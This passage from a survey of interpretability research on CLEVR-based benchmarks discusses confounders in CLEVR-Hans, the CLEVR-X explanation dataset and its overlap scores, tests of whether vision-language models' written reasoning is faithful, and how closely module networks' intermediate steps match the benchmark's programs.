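A user who doesn't know the full rule may still know that one attribute is irrelevant. Stammer and colleagues tested this with a single instruction for all images, that grey should never matter. It requires a different explanation error, because the user now marks what the model should ignore:

`explanation error = Σ (A_d × s_d)²`

`A_d` is 1 for every entry in the "grey" column and 0 elsewhere. `s_d` is the gradient of the summed log class probabilities with respect to entry *d*. Unlike Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, this gradient can be non-zero when an object isn't grey, so the penalty also applies to those objects.

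| Training | Test accuracy, class 1 | Test accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.98% | 81.71% |
| "Never grey" | 83.50% | 83.26% |

Class 1 gained about 30 points, while overall accuracy rose by less than two. The other two classes must therefore have fallen from an average of about 96 percent to about 83 percent. Stammer and colleagues describe the overall effect as a minor advantage, but the instruction seems to have moved many of the errors to other classes, possibly because the model chose class 1 too often once it no longer required a grey cube. Overall accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of more than six points.

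The instruction has to be narrow. The example of feedback in the paper's introduction, "never focus on the color", would remove information that the model needs for class 3, which is defined by a blue and a yellow sphere.

### Supplying the rules from the start

*Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (Shindo, Dhami and Kersting, 2021) avoided the problem by giving its model the class rules as a logic program. The model also starts with slot attention, but turns the result into probable facts, such as "object 1 is a cube", and then applies the rules to them.

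Suppose object 1 is large with probability 0.99 and a cube with probability 0.98, and object 2 is large with probability 0.99 and a cylinder with probability 0.97. If both objects are certainly present, the class 1 rule has a value of 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.93 for this pair. The model does the same for every pair and combines the results with a smooth version of "or". Colour isn't part of the calculation, so a red cube gives the same value as a grey one.

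On CLEVR-Hans3, the model scored 98.18 percent on validation images and 98.40 percent on test images. Shindo and colleagues describe it as robust to confounded data "if the classification rules are available". That condition is essential because the model never had to learn a rule for class 1, so it did not learn that grey was irrelevant.

Both studies trained slot attention in the same way, so this result makes it unlikely that mistakes in recognising objects account for the whole gap between the corrected model's 91.31 percent in the earlier experiment and a perfect score. When Stammer and colleagues corrected the model with error-free tables, it reached near-perfect test accuracy, which suggests that small mistakes in the table also interfered with learning the rule.

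The logic-based model was less accurate on CLEVR-Hans7, scoring 92.19 percent on the test images even though its rules were correct. These rules depend on more objects and on learned notions of "left", "right" and "in front", so the model has more chances to make errors.

### Uses from 2024 to 2026

CLEVR-Hans has become a common test for models that work with objects or concepts. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) combines slot attention with a symbolic procedure in which earlier cases count for or against a class. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025) uses agents that exchange information about objects. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to select 12 concepts from an image and another to classify the image from them. During training, a third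 network selects misleading concepts to make the classifier harder to fool.

| Model on CLEVR-Hans3 | Tested by | Validation, with confounders | Test, without confounders | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Stammer and colleagues | 99.55% | 70.34% | 29.2 |
| Object-centric agents | *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* | 78.50% | 52.58% | 25.9 |
| Neuro-symbolic model from 2021, retrained | de Olim Gaul and colleagues | 98.86% | 82.43% | 16.4 |
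| ResNet-18 | de Olim Gaul and colleagues | 59.02% | 48.71% | 10.3 |
| Selected concepts | Turan and colleagues | 99.44% | 94.21% | 5.2 |
| All concepts, non-linear classifier | Turan and colleagues | 98.70% | 95.04% | 3.7 |
| Case-based reasoning | de Olim Gaul and colleagues | 75.59% | 75.13% | 0.5 |

The same planted confounders produced gaps ranging from almost nothing to 29 points, so the dataset alone can't show how strongly a model relies on them. The retrained neuro-symbolic model came close to its 2021 result, which is reassuring about the dataset.

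A small gap can also have an uninteresting cause, since a model that guessed at random would have no gap. The case-based model does much better than guessing, and its stable accuracy suggests that it doesn't depend on the confounders. But its designers choose combinations of attributes before the reasoning starts, and if those combinations leave out grey, the model can't use it. De Olim Gaul and colleagues conclude that some form of symbolic reasoning appears necessary for high accuracy unless the model is very large. Their ResNet-18 baseline is weak support for this, because Turan and colleagues reached 97.87 percent with a ResNet-18 on a version of CLEVR-Hans3 without confounders, and the 2021 CNN scored over 99 percent on the confounded validation images.

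Prior knowledge can have a similar effect to supplied rules. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the logic-based model NEUMANN avoids the confounders, and attributes this to the model's carefully designed background knowledge and its perception module, which was pretrained on CLEVR.

Turan and colleagues tested a different remedy by adding images without confounders to the training and validation data. With 105 such images, the test accuracy of their concept-selecting model rose from 94.21 to 97.11 percent, and with 525 it reached 98.88 percent. The non-linear classifier that receives all the concepts improved less, staying at about 95 percent with 105 images and reaching 96.13 percent with 525. Without the added images, this classifier had slightly higher test accuracy than the concept-selecting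 model, although Turan and colleagues state the opposite in their text. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

*Where is the Truth?* (2024) changes the confounder over time, using CLEVR scenes in three successive tasks. The true rule is the same in each task: positive images contain a sphere and a small cube. The confounder is blue in the first task, metal in the second and large in the third. In one version, each confounding feature appears only in the positive images of its own task. A model could then classify the images from all three tasks by checking for anything blue, metal or large, so it wouldn't need to learn the true rule even if it were trained on the combined data.

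Most of these results concern accuracy, which shows whether a model depends on a cue but not whether its explanations reveal it. Turan and colleagues do compare explanations. Their pixel-based model produced broad masks that often covered whole objects or irrelevant background, while their concept-based model produced short lists of attributes. They write that one of these lists, "small cube and small metal sphere", recovers the class rule. The published rule for class 2 is a small sphere and a small metal cube. This may just be a slip in the wording, but if the list is accurate, it contains the planted confounder, the metal sphere, and omits the requirement that the cube be metal. Readers can notice this because the list gives attributes for each object, whereas a heatmap over the same two objects would look the same in either case.

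## CLEVR-X: written explanations that are correct by construction

Unlike a heatmap, a sentence can name an attribute or state a relation, such as which cube is to the right of which sphere. *CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) adds 3.6 million written explanations to about 850,000 CLEVR questions, so researchers can compare a model's explanation with one known to be right.

People wrote the explanations in earlier datasets, and the quality varied. An explanation in VQA-X, a dataset based on photographs, may depend on knowing what cars looked like in the 1950s. Many explanations in another dataset, e-SNLI-VE, just repeat the claim, for example that a woman who holds a child is holding a child.

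### From a program to a sentence

To write an explanation, the CLEVR-X code reruns the question's functional program on the scene graph and records the objects that each filter, relation and same-attribute function returns. It then chooses to mention the attributes in the question, the one the question asks for, and always the shape, because the shape serves as the noun. Finally, it fills in a sentence template.

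The question "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?" gives the following record for the invented five-object scene used earlier.

| Function | Result | What goes into the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| `filter_color` (yellow) | the yellow sphere and the yellow cylinder | nothing, because the next filter narrows this set |
| `filter_shape` (sphere) | the yellow sphere | "the yellow sphere" |
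| `relate` (right) | the yellow cylinder, the cyan cube and the green sphere | only the relation, because the next filter narrows this set |
| `filter_shape` (cube) | the cyan cube | "a cube" |
| `query_color` | cyan | "cyan" |

A template in the style of CLEVR-X turns this into "There is a cyan cube which is on the right side of the yellow sphere." Both objects are also small and made of rubber, but the question doesn't mention size or material, so the sentence leaves them out.

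The explanation also omits the yellow cylinder, which CLEVR-XAI's Union mask would include. Salewski and colleagues drop such intermediate sets to keep the sentences readable. This is a sensible choice of style, but it has nothing to do with which parts of the image a network uses.

Most questions have several valid explanations. The code varies the template and the order of the objects, and it picks synonyms for words that the question doesn't use. If the question is "Is there a small object?", the explanation may call the object a cube or a box, but it can't replace "small" with "tiny". Salewski and colleagues kept up to ten explanations per question, with an average of 4.3. The explanations average 21.5 words, and the whole dataset uses only 96 different words.

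Explanations are correct by construction only if the code that generates them works as intended. *VLM-UQBench* audited 600 of its own questions, generated from CLEVR scene graphs, and flagged 138. In 21 of these the answer contradicted the scene, and most of the others had an ambiguous reference or more than one correct answer. CLEVR-X has less room for such mistakes because it uses CLEVR's original questions, whose generator already rejects ambiguous references.

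### The user study

Salewski and colleagues checked the explanations with 134 online workers. In each task, a worker saw an image, a question and two explanations, and had to answer the question correctly before choosing an explanation. For each of two tests, the researchers sampled 100 explanations from each of nine question types, and three workers judged each sample.

In the completeness test, the researchers made the second explanation by removing at least one necessary object from the record and generating the sentence again, so workers couldn't identify it by its grammar. Workers chose the complete version 92.2 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. In the relevance test, the second explanation came from a similar question and didn't match the image. Workers chose the right one 92.5 percent of the time.

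Workers judged completeness correctly for 100 percent of questions without relations, but for only 77 percent of questions that compare two counts. Some workers got every item of certain types wrong, so they may have misunderstood the task.

The study shows that people can read the sentences and tell them from damaged ones. It didn't test any model, so it can't show whether the sentences describe how any model works.

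### What an overlap score measures

Researchers grade a model's explanation automatically by comparing its wording with the reference explanations. The best-known score for this is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. For each length from one to four words, BLEU-4 calculates the share of word sequences in the generated sentence that also occur in a reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the sentence is too short.

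Suppose the only reference is the 15-word sentence about the cyan cube, and a model writes the same sentence with "left" instead of "right". One changed word breaks one single word, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four:

`BLEU-4 = (14/15 × 12/14 × 10/13 × 8/12)^(1/4) ≈ 0.80`

On the usual scale up to 100, the false sentence scores 80. The true sentence "To the right of the yellow sphere stands a cyan cube" scores about 26 because it is shorter and has a different word order. More references reduce this penalty on true sentences that are worded differently. Salewski and colleagues found that BLEU-4 reaches 95 percent of its final value with nearly three references per question. CLEVR-X can usually supply that many, but e-SNLI-VE has only one.

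They also report three related scores. METEOR counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order, and CIDEr gives more weight to informative words such as colours. These scores can mislead too. Asked whether there were any small matte cubes, one model wrongly answered "yes" and explained, "There is a small matte cube." The reference was "There are no small matte cubes." The model's explanation means the opposite of the reference, but it scored 76.9 on METEOR and 0 on BLEU-4.

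### Two models and their scores

Salewski and colleagues trained two existing models to answer CLEVR questions and explain the answers. PJ-X (Pointing and Justification) writes a justification after answering. FM (Faithful Multimodal) has an extra component that pushes its answer, explanation and attention over the image to agree. As a baseline, they picked a random answer and explanation from the training data.

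| Model | Correct answers | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | 3.6% | 10.9 | 16.6 | 35.3 | 30.4 |
| FM | 80.3% | 78.8 | 52.5 | 85.8 | 566.8 |
| PJ-X | 63.0% | 87.4 | 58.9 | 93.4 | 639.8 |

PJ-X's explanations score higher than FM's, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Each model's explanations were scored only on the questions it answered correctly, since no correct explanation can justify a wrong answer. PJ-X answered fewer questions correctly, so it was graded on a smaller set, which probably contained fewer hard questions. If every wrong answer counted as zero, FM would lead on METEOR by roughly 42 to 37.

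Both models had a BLEU-4 of only about 23 on VQA-X. Salewski and colleagues attribute the higher scores on CLEVR-X to its small vocabulary and longer sentences, which make matches easier, so those scores don't mean the models explain CLEVR better.

PJ-X's METEOR score was 63.3 for questions about an attribute, 57.3 for counting questions and 55.6 for yes/no questions. It fell only slightly as the number of relations in a question increased, from 64.9 with none to 62.1 with three.

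### Justifying an answer and reporting how it came about

An explanation may say that the answer is "cyan" because there is a cyan cube to the right of the yellow sphere, which can be checked against CLEVR's records. It may also say that the model arrived at "cyan" by finding the sphere and looking to its right. That can't be checked against the records, because it is a claim about the model.

The rightmost-cube network from earlier, which ignores the sphere, could also be trained to write explanations. Its reference sentences would come from the program, so they would be the same ones given to a network that follows the program. Training would therefore reward the first network for mentioning a sphere it didn't use. If both networks learned to reproduce the sentences, both would score 100, even though the sentences would wrongly describe how the first network reached its answers.

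The generator may not need the image either. Every content word in the example sentence is already in the question except "cyan", which is the answer, so a program could write the sentence by rearranging the question and the answer. Rearranging doesn't work for all questions, because an explanation for "How many small things are there?" has to name shapes that appear only in the image. But it may partly explain why PJ-X scored highest on attribute questions.

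Confusingly, researchers use "faithful" for both claims. FM's explanations are meant to be faithful to the image. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) also uses "visual faithfulness" for whether a model's written steps match the picture, and has other vision-language models judge this. It stresses that a model can reach a correct answer through steps that don't match. More important here, steps that match the picture perfectly may still have played no part in the answer.

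The second claim is harder to test. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a master's thesis, altered a model in ways that should have made its explanations more faithful to its reasoning, but the thesis's metrics didn't show the expected increase on VQA-X or for the images in e-SNLI-VE.

### Changing an object that the sentence names

A direct test is to change something in the scene that the explanation mentions and see whether the model's answer changes. In the invented scene, the answer to "How many cubes are to the right of the yellow sphere?" is "one", and a CLEVR-X explanation would mention the sphere and one cube. If the sphere moves to the far left, past the red cube, the correct answer becomes "two". A model that still answers "one" wasn't using the sphere's position, even if its explanation mentions it. The tester should also move an object that the explanation leaves out, such as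 the green sphere, to check that the model doesn't react to just any change.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to photographs. An image editor removed one object from each picture, and the researchers measured how much the answer probabilities of eight open models shifted. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

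| Order of output | Questions about photographs (A-OKVQA) | Does a statement fit the photograph? (SNLI-VE) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | 0.303 | 0.264 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 0.200 | 0.129 |

The figures are average correlations between the size of the shift and whether the object appeared in the model's explanation, with 0 meaning no link. The link is weak, and it is weaker for reasoning written before the answer, which one might expect to be more faithful. A manual check found a correct edit and description in only 124 of 141 examples. CLEVR's generator could avoid most of this noise by rendering the scene again without the object.

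Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, come closer to CLEVR-X. CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects, also comes with programs, and they turned each program into a chain of written steps. Each step gives a time span and a box around the object it concerns. They trained small vision-language models to write such chains, then blacked out the boxes a model had cited and asked it again.

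On CLEVRER, this made 9.7 percent of the correct answers wrong, while blacking out boxes of the same size elsewhere made 4.5 percent wrong. On NExT-QA, a set of real videos without programs, the figures were 2.3 and 2.1 percent, even though the boxes there also passed a check for being on the right object. Part of the reason is that the object usually stays visible in other frames.

The CLEVRER result shows that the cited objects matter to the answer, but not that the model used the written chain to reach it, because models that wrote no chain depended on the same objects. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy make this point themselves and note that they didn't alter the text of the chains.

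### Right answers with wrong steps

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions that combine two counts by first writing down each count. They then compared the written counts with the results of CLEVR's programs on 33,723 test questions.

| Written counts | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 31,651 | 0 |
| At least one wrong | 517 | 1,555 |

A quarter of the wrong pairs still led to the right answer, but wrong pairs had become rare, so only 1.6 percent of right answers came with a wrong count. That share depends heavily on the question. In another task, the same kind of model had to count three groups of objects and name the group with the middle count. There, 72 of 386 right answers, or 19 percent, came with a wrong count, because a small miscount often leaves the order of the groups unchanged.

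The answers, including the wrong ones, almost always followed from the written counts. This is better evidence about how the model reached its answers than a high overlap score, because if the model didn't use the counts, its answers would presumably contradict them now and then. Accuracy also depended on the order of writing. It was 95.4 percent with the counts before the answer, 93.5 percent with the counts after it, and 93.7 percent with no counts. Still, a hidden miscount could have caused both the written count and the wrong answer.

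A more direct check is to give the model false values, as Wang and colleagues did with questions about charts, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B before the training. Given the image and the correct values, the model answered 85.4 percent of the questions correctly. Given values that should have changed the answer, it still gave the original answer 45.7 percent of the time, so the text clearly influenced the model but often did not override the image.

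A written count also leaves out most of the program. "Three" may be correct even if the model counted the wrong three objects. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compares longer explanations with reference steps and finds that all 20 models it tested leave out more than they get wrong. In one geometry problem, a model's three steps all matched the reference, which had 25 steps. These omissions are hard to interpret because a model that took a shortcut and reported it accurately would also leave steps out.

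In *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning*, Pyo, Jung and colleagues (2026) had a model write out the objects selected at every step. Like the CLEVR-X sentences, their training texts come from queries that a program runs on generated scenes, here simple maps and 3D shapes. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on several versions of the texts.

| Training text | All questions | Five-step questions |
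|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 59.9% | 44.7% |
| Correct steps and answer | 67.5% | 55.1% |
| Partly false steps and answer | 62.0% | 40.4% |

Correct steps helped most on long questions, where false steps made the model less accurate than it was with no steps. The model's answers evidently depend on the kind of steps it learned to write. But accuracy is an average over thousands of questions, and a model that benefits from writing steps overall may still have reached any particular answer in some other way.

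## Module networks: comparing a model's intermediate steps with the program

Neural module networks compute an answer through a sequence of steps, whereas a model that writes out its steps as text can give an answer that doesn't depend on them. A program generator turns the question into a sequence of functions. A separate small neural network, called a module, carries out each function and passes its result to the next module. Researchers can compare any module's output with the result of the same step in CLEVR's own program.

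Early module networks produced readable steps but did badly on CLEVR. The original design reached an accuracy of only 72.1 percent. A later one reached 96.9 percent, but its modules exchanged large blocks of numbers that people can't interpret. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) introduced TbD-net, a network designed to combine high accuracy with readable steps. Most of its modules can pass on only an attention mask, a grid with one value between 0 and 1 for each region of the image.

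### One question, module by module

TbD-net first runs the image through ResNet-101, a pretrained image network, and a few further layers to produce 128 numbers, or features, for each cell of a 14 × 14 grid. An Attention module, which performs a CLEVR filter operation, multiplies each cell's features by the incoming mask's value for that cell and computes a new mask from the result. A mask value of 0.98 leaves a cell's features almost unchanged, while a value of 0.01 reduces each feature to a hundredth of its original value.

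The table follows "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?" through the invented five-object scene from the earlier sections. The last column gives the output of a network that works as intended. The table skips `unique`, which doesn't change the selection.

| Program function | Program's result | Module | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `scene` | all five objects | none | a mask of ones |
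| `filter_color` (yellow) | the yellow sphere and the yellow cylinder | Attention[yellow] | a mask on both yellow objects |
| `filter_shape` (sphere) | the yellow sphere | Attention[sphere] | a mask on the yellow sphere |
| `relate` (right) | the yellow cylinder, the cyan cube and the green sphere | Relate[right] | a mask on everything to the right of the sphere, including bare ground |
| `filter_shape` (cube) | the cyan cube | Attention[cube] | a mask on the cyan cube |
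| `query_color` | cyan | Query[color] | features, from which a classifier picks "cyan" |

The match is close but not exact. CLEVR's `relate` returns objects, whereas the Relate module highlights a whole region of the image, and the next module then finds the cube there. The Query module outputs a block of features instead of a mask. The same type of module also does the counting, so when a question compares two numbers, TbD-net has two blocks of features that one can't read, unlike the two counts in the program.

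Two modules need no training. The And module takes the smaller of two mask values in each cell, and the Or module takes the larger. The most complicated module, Same, finds the cell with the highest mask value, compares its features with those of every other cell, and highlights the objects that share the attribute.

These masks have an advantage over heatmaps, which estimate afterwards what mattered. Mascharka and colleagues applied a gradient-based heatmap to the intermediate step of an earlier module network that locates a brown cylinder. The heatmap changed when they replaced the final function to ask for the cylinder's size instead of its colour, although the intermediate step was the same. TbD-net computes each mask before the later modules run, so those modules can't affect the mask.

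### Faulty masks and two repairs

The first version of TbD-net answered 98.7 percent of CLEVR's test questions correctly, but its masks were less accurate. Mascharka and colleagues generated 1,000 new images with 10,000 questions and checked whether the centre of mass of each highlighted region lay on a correct object. Recall is the share of correct objects that the masks highlighted, and precision is the share of highlighted regions centred on a correct object.

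| Version | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| With a penalty on attention | 98.5% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| With the penalty and a finer grid | 99.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The low precision came mostly from faint attention on the background. Without the background, precision was 0.95. Mascharka and colleagues suspect that training never removed this noise because the Query modules could ignore empty ground, so the noise didn't cause wrong answers. They added a small penalty on all attention, and the noise faded.

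Another fault, overly coarse masks, did cause wrong answers. In one example, the network had to look at a narrow strip behind one object and in front of another. On the 14 × 14 grid, the mask could not isolate the strip, and the network answered "sphere" when the object was a cylinder. With a 28 × 28 grid, it got the shape right.

The first repair more than doubled precision while accuracy fell slightly, so a network's accuracy is weak evidence of whether its masks are right. The final scores are excellent, but they cover only the Attention modules. The evidence for Relate and Same consists of individual examples. The centre of mass is also a lenient criterion, since a mask can extend onto a neighbouring object and still have its centre in the right place.

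Masks can also expose a shortcut. Mascharka and colleagues trained TbD-net on Condition A of CLEVR-CoGenT, in which cubes and cylinders have separate palettes, and accuracy fell from 98.8 to 75.4 percent when the palettes were swapped. In one image, the mask for "cube" covered the gray and blue cubes, missed a cyan one and put some attention on a brown cylinder. The mask for "brown" was correct. The researchers then measured how often the network identified each attribute correctly.

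| Attribute | Colour and shape combined as in training | Palettes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Colour | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The network's recognition of shape depended on colour, but its recognition of colour hardly depended on shape. As CLEVR-Hans showed, a heatmap over a grey cube can't reveal whether a model used "grey" or "cube". Here the module's name makes it possible to tell, because a "cube" module that skips cyan cubes must be using more than shape. But the fault is visible only in images with an unfamiliar combination of shape and colour, and the same module could produce perfect masks on images from Condition A.

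### Attention steps without a program

TbD-net learned from CLEVR's programs as well as its answers. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced the MAC network, which learns from the answers alone. MAC repeats one general-purpose step, normally 12 times. In each step, it selects some words of the question, uses them to weight the regions of the image, and adds the resulting information to a memory. Its training does not specify what any step should do. MAC reached 98.9 percent accuracy on CLEVR, about the same as TbD-net.

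Some of MAC's attention maps appear to follow the steps of a program. For one question about relative position, attention moved from a green ball to the red cylinder on its left, then to a yellow cylinder. Hudson and Manning take this as strong evidence that the model reasons from one object to the next, but they support this claim with selected examples. A systematic comparison with the program is harder for MAC than for TbD-net because none of MAC's steps corresponds to a particular function.

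Khan, Kuehne and colleagues (*Found a Reason for me?*, 2021) instead compared the maps with the program's last step. They generated new questions for CLEVR's images and drew boxes around the objects used in that step, which for the question about the yellow sphere would be the cyan cube alone. They then scored whichever of the network's maps fitted the boxes best, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. The lenient version requires a highlighted region to lie mostly inside a correct box, and the strict version also requires the two to be of similar size.

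| Network | Accuracy | Lenient F1 | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC, 4 steps | 97.7% | 34.6 | 19.7 |
| MAC, 6 steps | 98.0% | 38.2 | 16.4 |
| MAC, 12 steps | 98.5% | 37.3 | 11.6 |
| MAC with capsules, 6 steps | 98.0% | 60.3 | 36.1 |
| Stack-NMN | 96.2% | 59.1 | 42.1 |

Khan and colleagues added capsules, groups of units that each represent an object or part of one, to make the maps more precise. The two six-step networks are equally accurate, but one has far better maps. Stack-NMN, a module network trained with CLEVR's programs, is less accurate than plain MAC but matches the boxes much better. The boxes are rough estimates and the grid is coarse, which must lower all the scores. Khan and colleagues also used different settings to turn the two networks' maps into regions, so the exact gap means little.

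MAC's attention maps can match the program poorly even when the model uses information about the right objects. Features in a neighbouring cell of the image grid can describe part of an object, and MAC can use what it stored in memory several steps earlier. For the same reasons, the maps are an incomplete record of the information MAC used even when they match the program.

Readable steps may also give people false confidence. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) showed people the steps of MAC and of two versions of Stack-NMN. In some tasks, people rated how clear the steps were from 1 to 4. In others, they predicted whether the network's hidden answer would be right, which it was in half of the cases.

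| Network | Clarity | Correct predictions of success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, trained with programs | 3.47 | 54.5% |
| Stack-NMN, trained without programs | 3.33 | 62.5% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% |

The version with the clearest steps gave people no reliable advantage over guessing. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned to imitate the programs it was shown while answering the questions in some other way. The margins of error are about seven points, so the difference between the versions could be due to chance. Still, the clarity ratings evidently didn't measure how well people understood the network.

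### Running the program on a predicted table

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used neural networks only to read the image and the question. One set of networks finds the objects and records each object's shape, size, colour, material and position in a table. Another network translates the question into a program, which ordinary Python code then runs on the table.

The system answered 99.8 percent of CLEVR questions correctly after learning from 270 example programs (three for each question family), 4,000 images with labelled objects, and a large set of questions with answers only. Each intermediate result is an exact set of objects, a number or an attribute value, so one can compare it directly with the result of CLEVR's program. From the table onwards, the steps faithfully explain the answer because no other calculation leads to it. The system also cannot use the rightmost-cube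 shortcut, because the translating network never receives the image and the code has no function for "rightmost".

A module network's program can be wrong even though it is visible. Yi and colleagues found that IEP, an earlier module network, tended to produce long, incorrect programs that led to the right answer. Trained on 9,000 example programs, IEP recovered only about half of the true programs. Hudson and Manning list its answer accuracy with that many examples as 88.6 percent, so many of its right answers must have come from programs that differed from CLEVR's. Some differences may have been harmless, such as two filters in reverse order. Yi and colleagues' own system recovered 88 percent of the programs with only 500 examples.

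Neural networks produce the table, and the steps don't show how. On CLEVR-CoGenT, accuracy fell from 99.8 percent in Condition A to 63.9 percent in Condition B, a worse result than TbD-net's. The network that recognises attributes had learned to infer shape from colour. Someone who checks the table can see that it lists a cyan cube as a cylinder, but not why. Yi and colleagues confirmed the cause by giving the shape network grey images, which raised accuracy in Condition B to 98.4 percent without any training on the new combinations.

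### When a module does another module's work

TbD-net's masks matched the program very well, but its design doesn't guarantee this. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) showed how far a module's behavior can differ from what its name suggests. The paper used two datasets other than CLEVR: NLVR2, in which a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true, and DROP, whose questions about written passages often require counting or arithmetic.

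The program for "All the dogs are black" finds the dogs, filters for the black ones and compares the two counts. One network correctly answered "false" for a pair of photographs, but its `find` module had missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues explain that `find` was doing part of the filtering. Anyone reading the program would assume the network had located all the dogs.

Experts drew the correct boxes for each module on 536 NLVR2 examples, and the researchers compared these with the modules' outputs. They gave the networks the correct programs, so any mismatch was due to the modules. They call the agreement between boxes and outputs "module-wise faithfulness". It measures whether the program correctly describes the modules' outputs, which is only part of describing how the network reached its answer.

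| Network | Accuracy | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by plain addition | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Simple learned counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Simple learned counting module, `find` and `filter` pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with words kept separate | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The highest possible F1 was 0.89, because the network could choose only among boxes that an object detector proposed. The module network that answered most accurately had the least accurate intermediate steps, and the best remedies lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

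The counting module had so much influence because of its inputs. Suppose a photograph shows three llamas and `find` gives each of them a probability of only 0.1. Adding these probabilities gives 0.3, which is wrong, so training pushes them towards 1. The flexible module instead receives the image features of the boxes, weighted by these probabilities. It rescales the weighted sum, which removes much of the difference between 0.1 and 1, and can then compute the count from the features. Because the answer is already right, training does little to improve `find`. In a published example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities for most boxes, and the counting module still returned the correct count, three.

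The word representations could also let one module do another's work. The networks represented each word in the context of its sentence, so the representation of "car" in "red car" could include "red". A `find` module that should select all cars could then select only the red ones, leaving nothing for the filter to do. When asked for llamas, one network selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating. Blanking out the other words before computing the representation fixed this case.

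On DROP, some networks had a module that could answer directly from the text without the other steps. Removing it brought the modules' outputs closer to the expert annotations but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Training some modules on their own intermediate results also improved the outputs, without lowering the answer score.

### What a mask leaves out

These results don't transfer directly to TbD-net. NLVR2 has photographs and about 26,000 training examples with programs, while CLEVR has clean images and 700,000 training questions. TbD-net's Attention[yellow] module also appears in many different programs and receives no words, so it has no information about whether "sphere" or "cylinder" comes next. This makes it hard for a module to perform a neighbouring module's step.

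Modules can also get information about objects outside the mask. Almost every module receives the image features as well as a mask, and ResNet-101 computes the features of each cell from a large part of the image. The features under a mask on the cyan cube may therefore contain information about the yellow cylinder next to it. The Same module compares features across the whole image, whatever the mask highlights.

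Information can also pass through mask values too small to notice. If a mask has 0.9 on the cube and 0.02 on the sphere, only the cube looks highlighted, but the sphere's features still reach the next module at two percent strength, and that module could amplify them. The penalty on attention makes this harder, so it may have reduced such leakage in TbD-net as well as making the masks look cleaner. TbD-net's counting also resembles the flexible module in NLVR2, because it works from image features and could in principle correct for a poor mask.

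In MAC, more information can bypass the displayed attention maps, because the memory carries 512 numbers from step to step and the final classifier receives the question as well as the memory. A displayed map is therefore only one of several influences on the answer.

Overwriting a mask could test how much a network depends on it. If the last mask in the example were moved from the cyan cube to the red one, a network that relied on it should answer "red". An answer of "cyan" would show that the network had got the color from something other than that mask, even though every original mask had matched the program.

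### Program-executing models in 2025 and 2026

Running a program on a description of the scene remains a common design. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) keeps the three parts of the 2018 system for CLEVR, but uses a logic solver to derive the answer. In *Vis2State* (2026), a single vision-language model writes both a description of the image and a program. The program runs on the description alone, so it can't make up for anything the description leaves out. However, the model receives the result and may revise the description, the program or both before it answers, so the last program to run is not a full account of how the model arrived at the answer.

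Separating the parts also lets researchers locate errors. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj count this among CLEVR's strengths, since its programs can help distinguish a failed filter from a failed relation. *DeSpatial* (2026) does something similar for a model that uses software tools to answer questions about 3D scenes. It replaces the perception tool's output with annotated boxes and leaves the model to choose the objects, the remaining tools and the answer. Any remaining errors should come from those choices or from the annotations, which are known to contain mistakes. CLEVR's generator supplies the equivalent of these boxes, which largely eliminates annotation errors.

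*Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) runs generated code on images, extracts the variables after each block, and uses them to label individual reasoning steps as good or bad. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) shows such variables before and after training. In one case, a program's first step located fruit where there was none, and correcting this step changed the final answer from "yes" to "no". These are selected examples on photographs, so they don't show how often a program reaches the right answer despite a wrong step.

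Without a known program, researchers often use another model to judge the steps. The judge in *CodeV* (2025) accepts an image if it clearly shows any object that the question mentions. If the question asks about the cube to the right of the yellow sphere, an image of the sphere alone would pass. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which GPT-4o has to answer the question using only the visual evidence in the first model's reasoning. This tests whether the evidence is sufficient, but not whether the first model used it. Uppaal and colleagues have the judge check only the steps that describe the image, not the inferences drawn from them.

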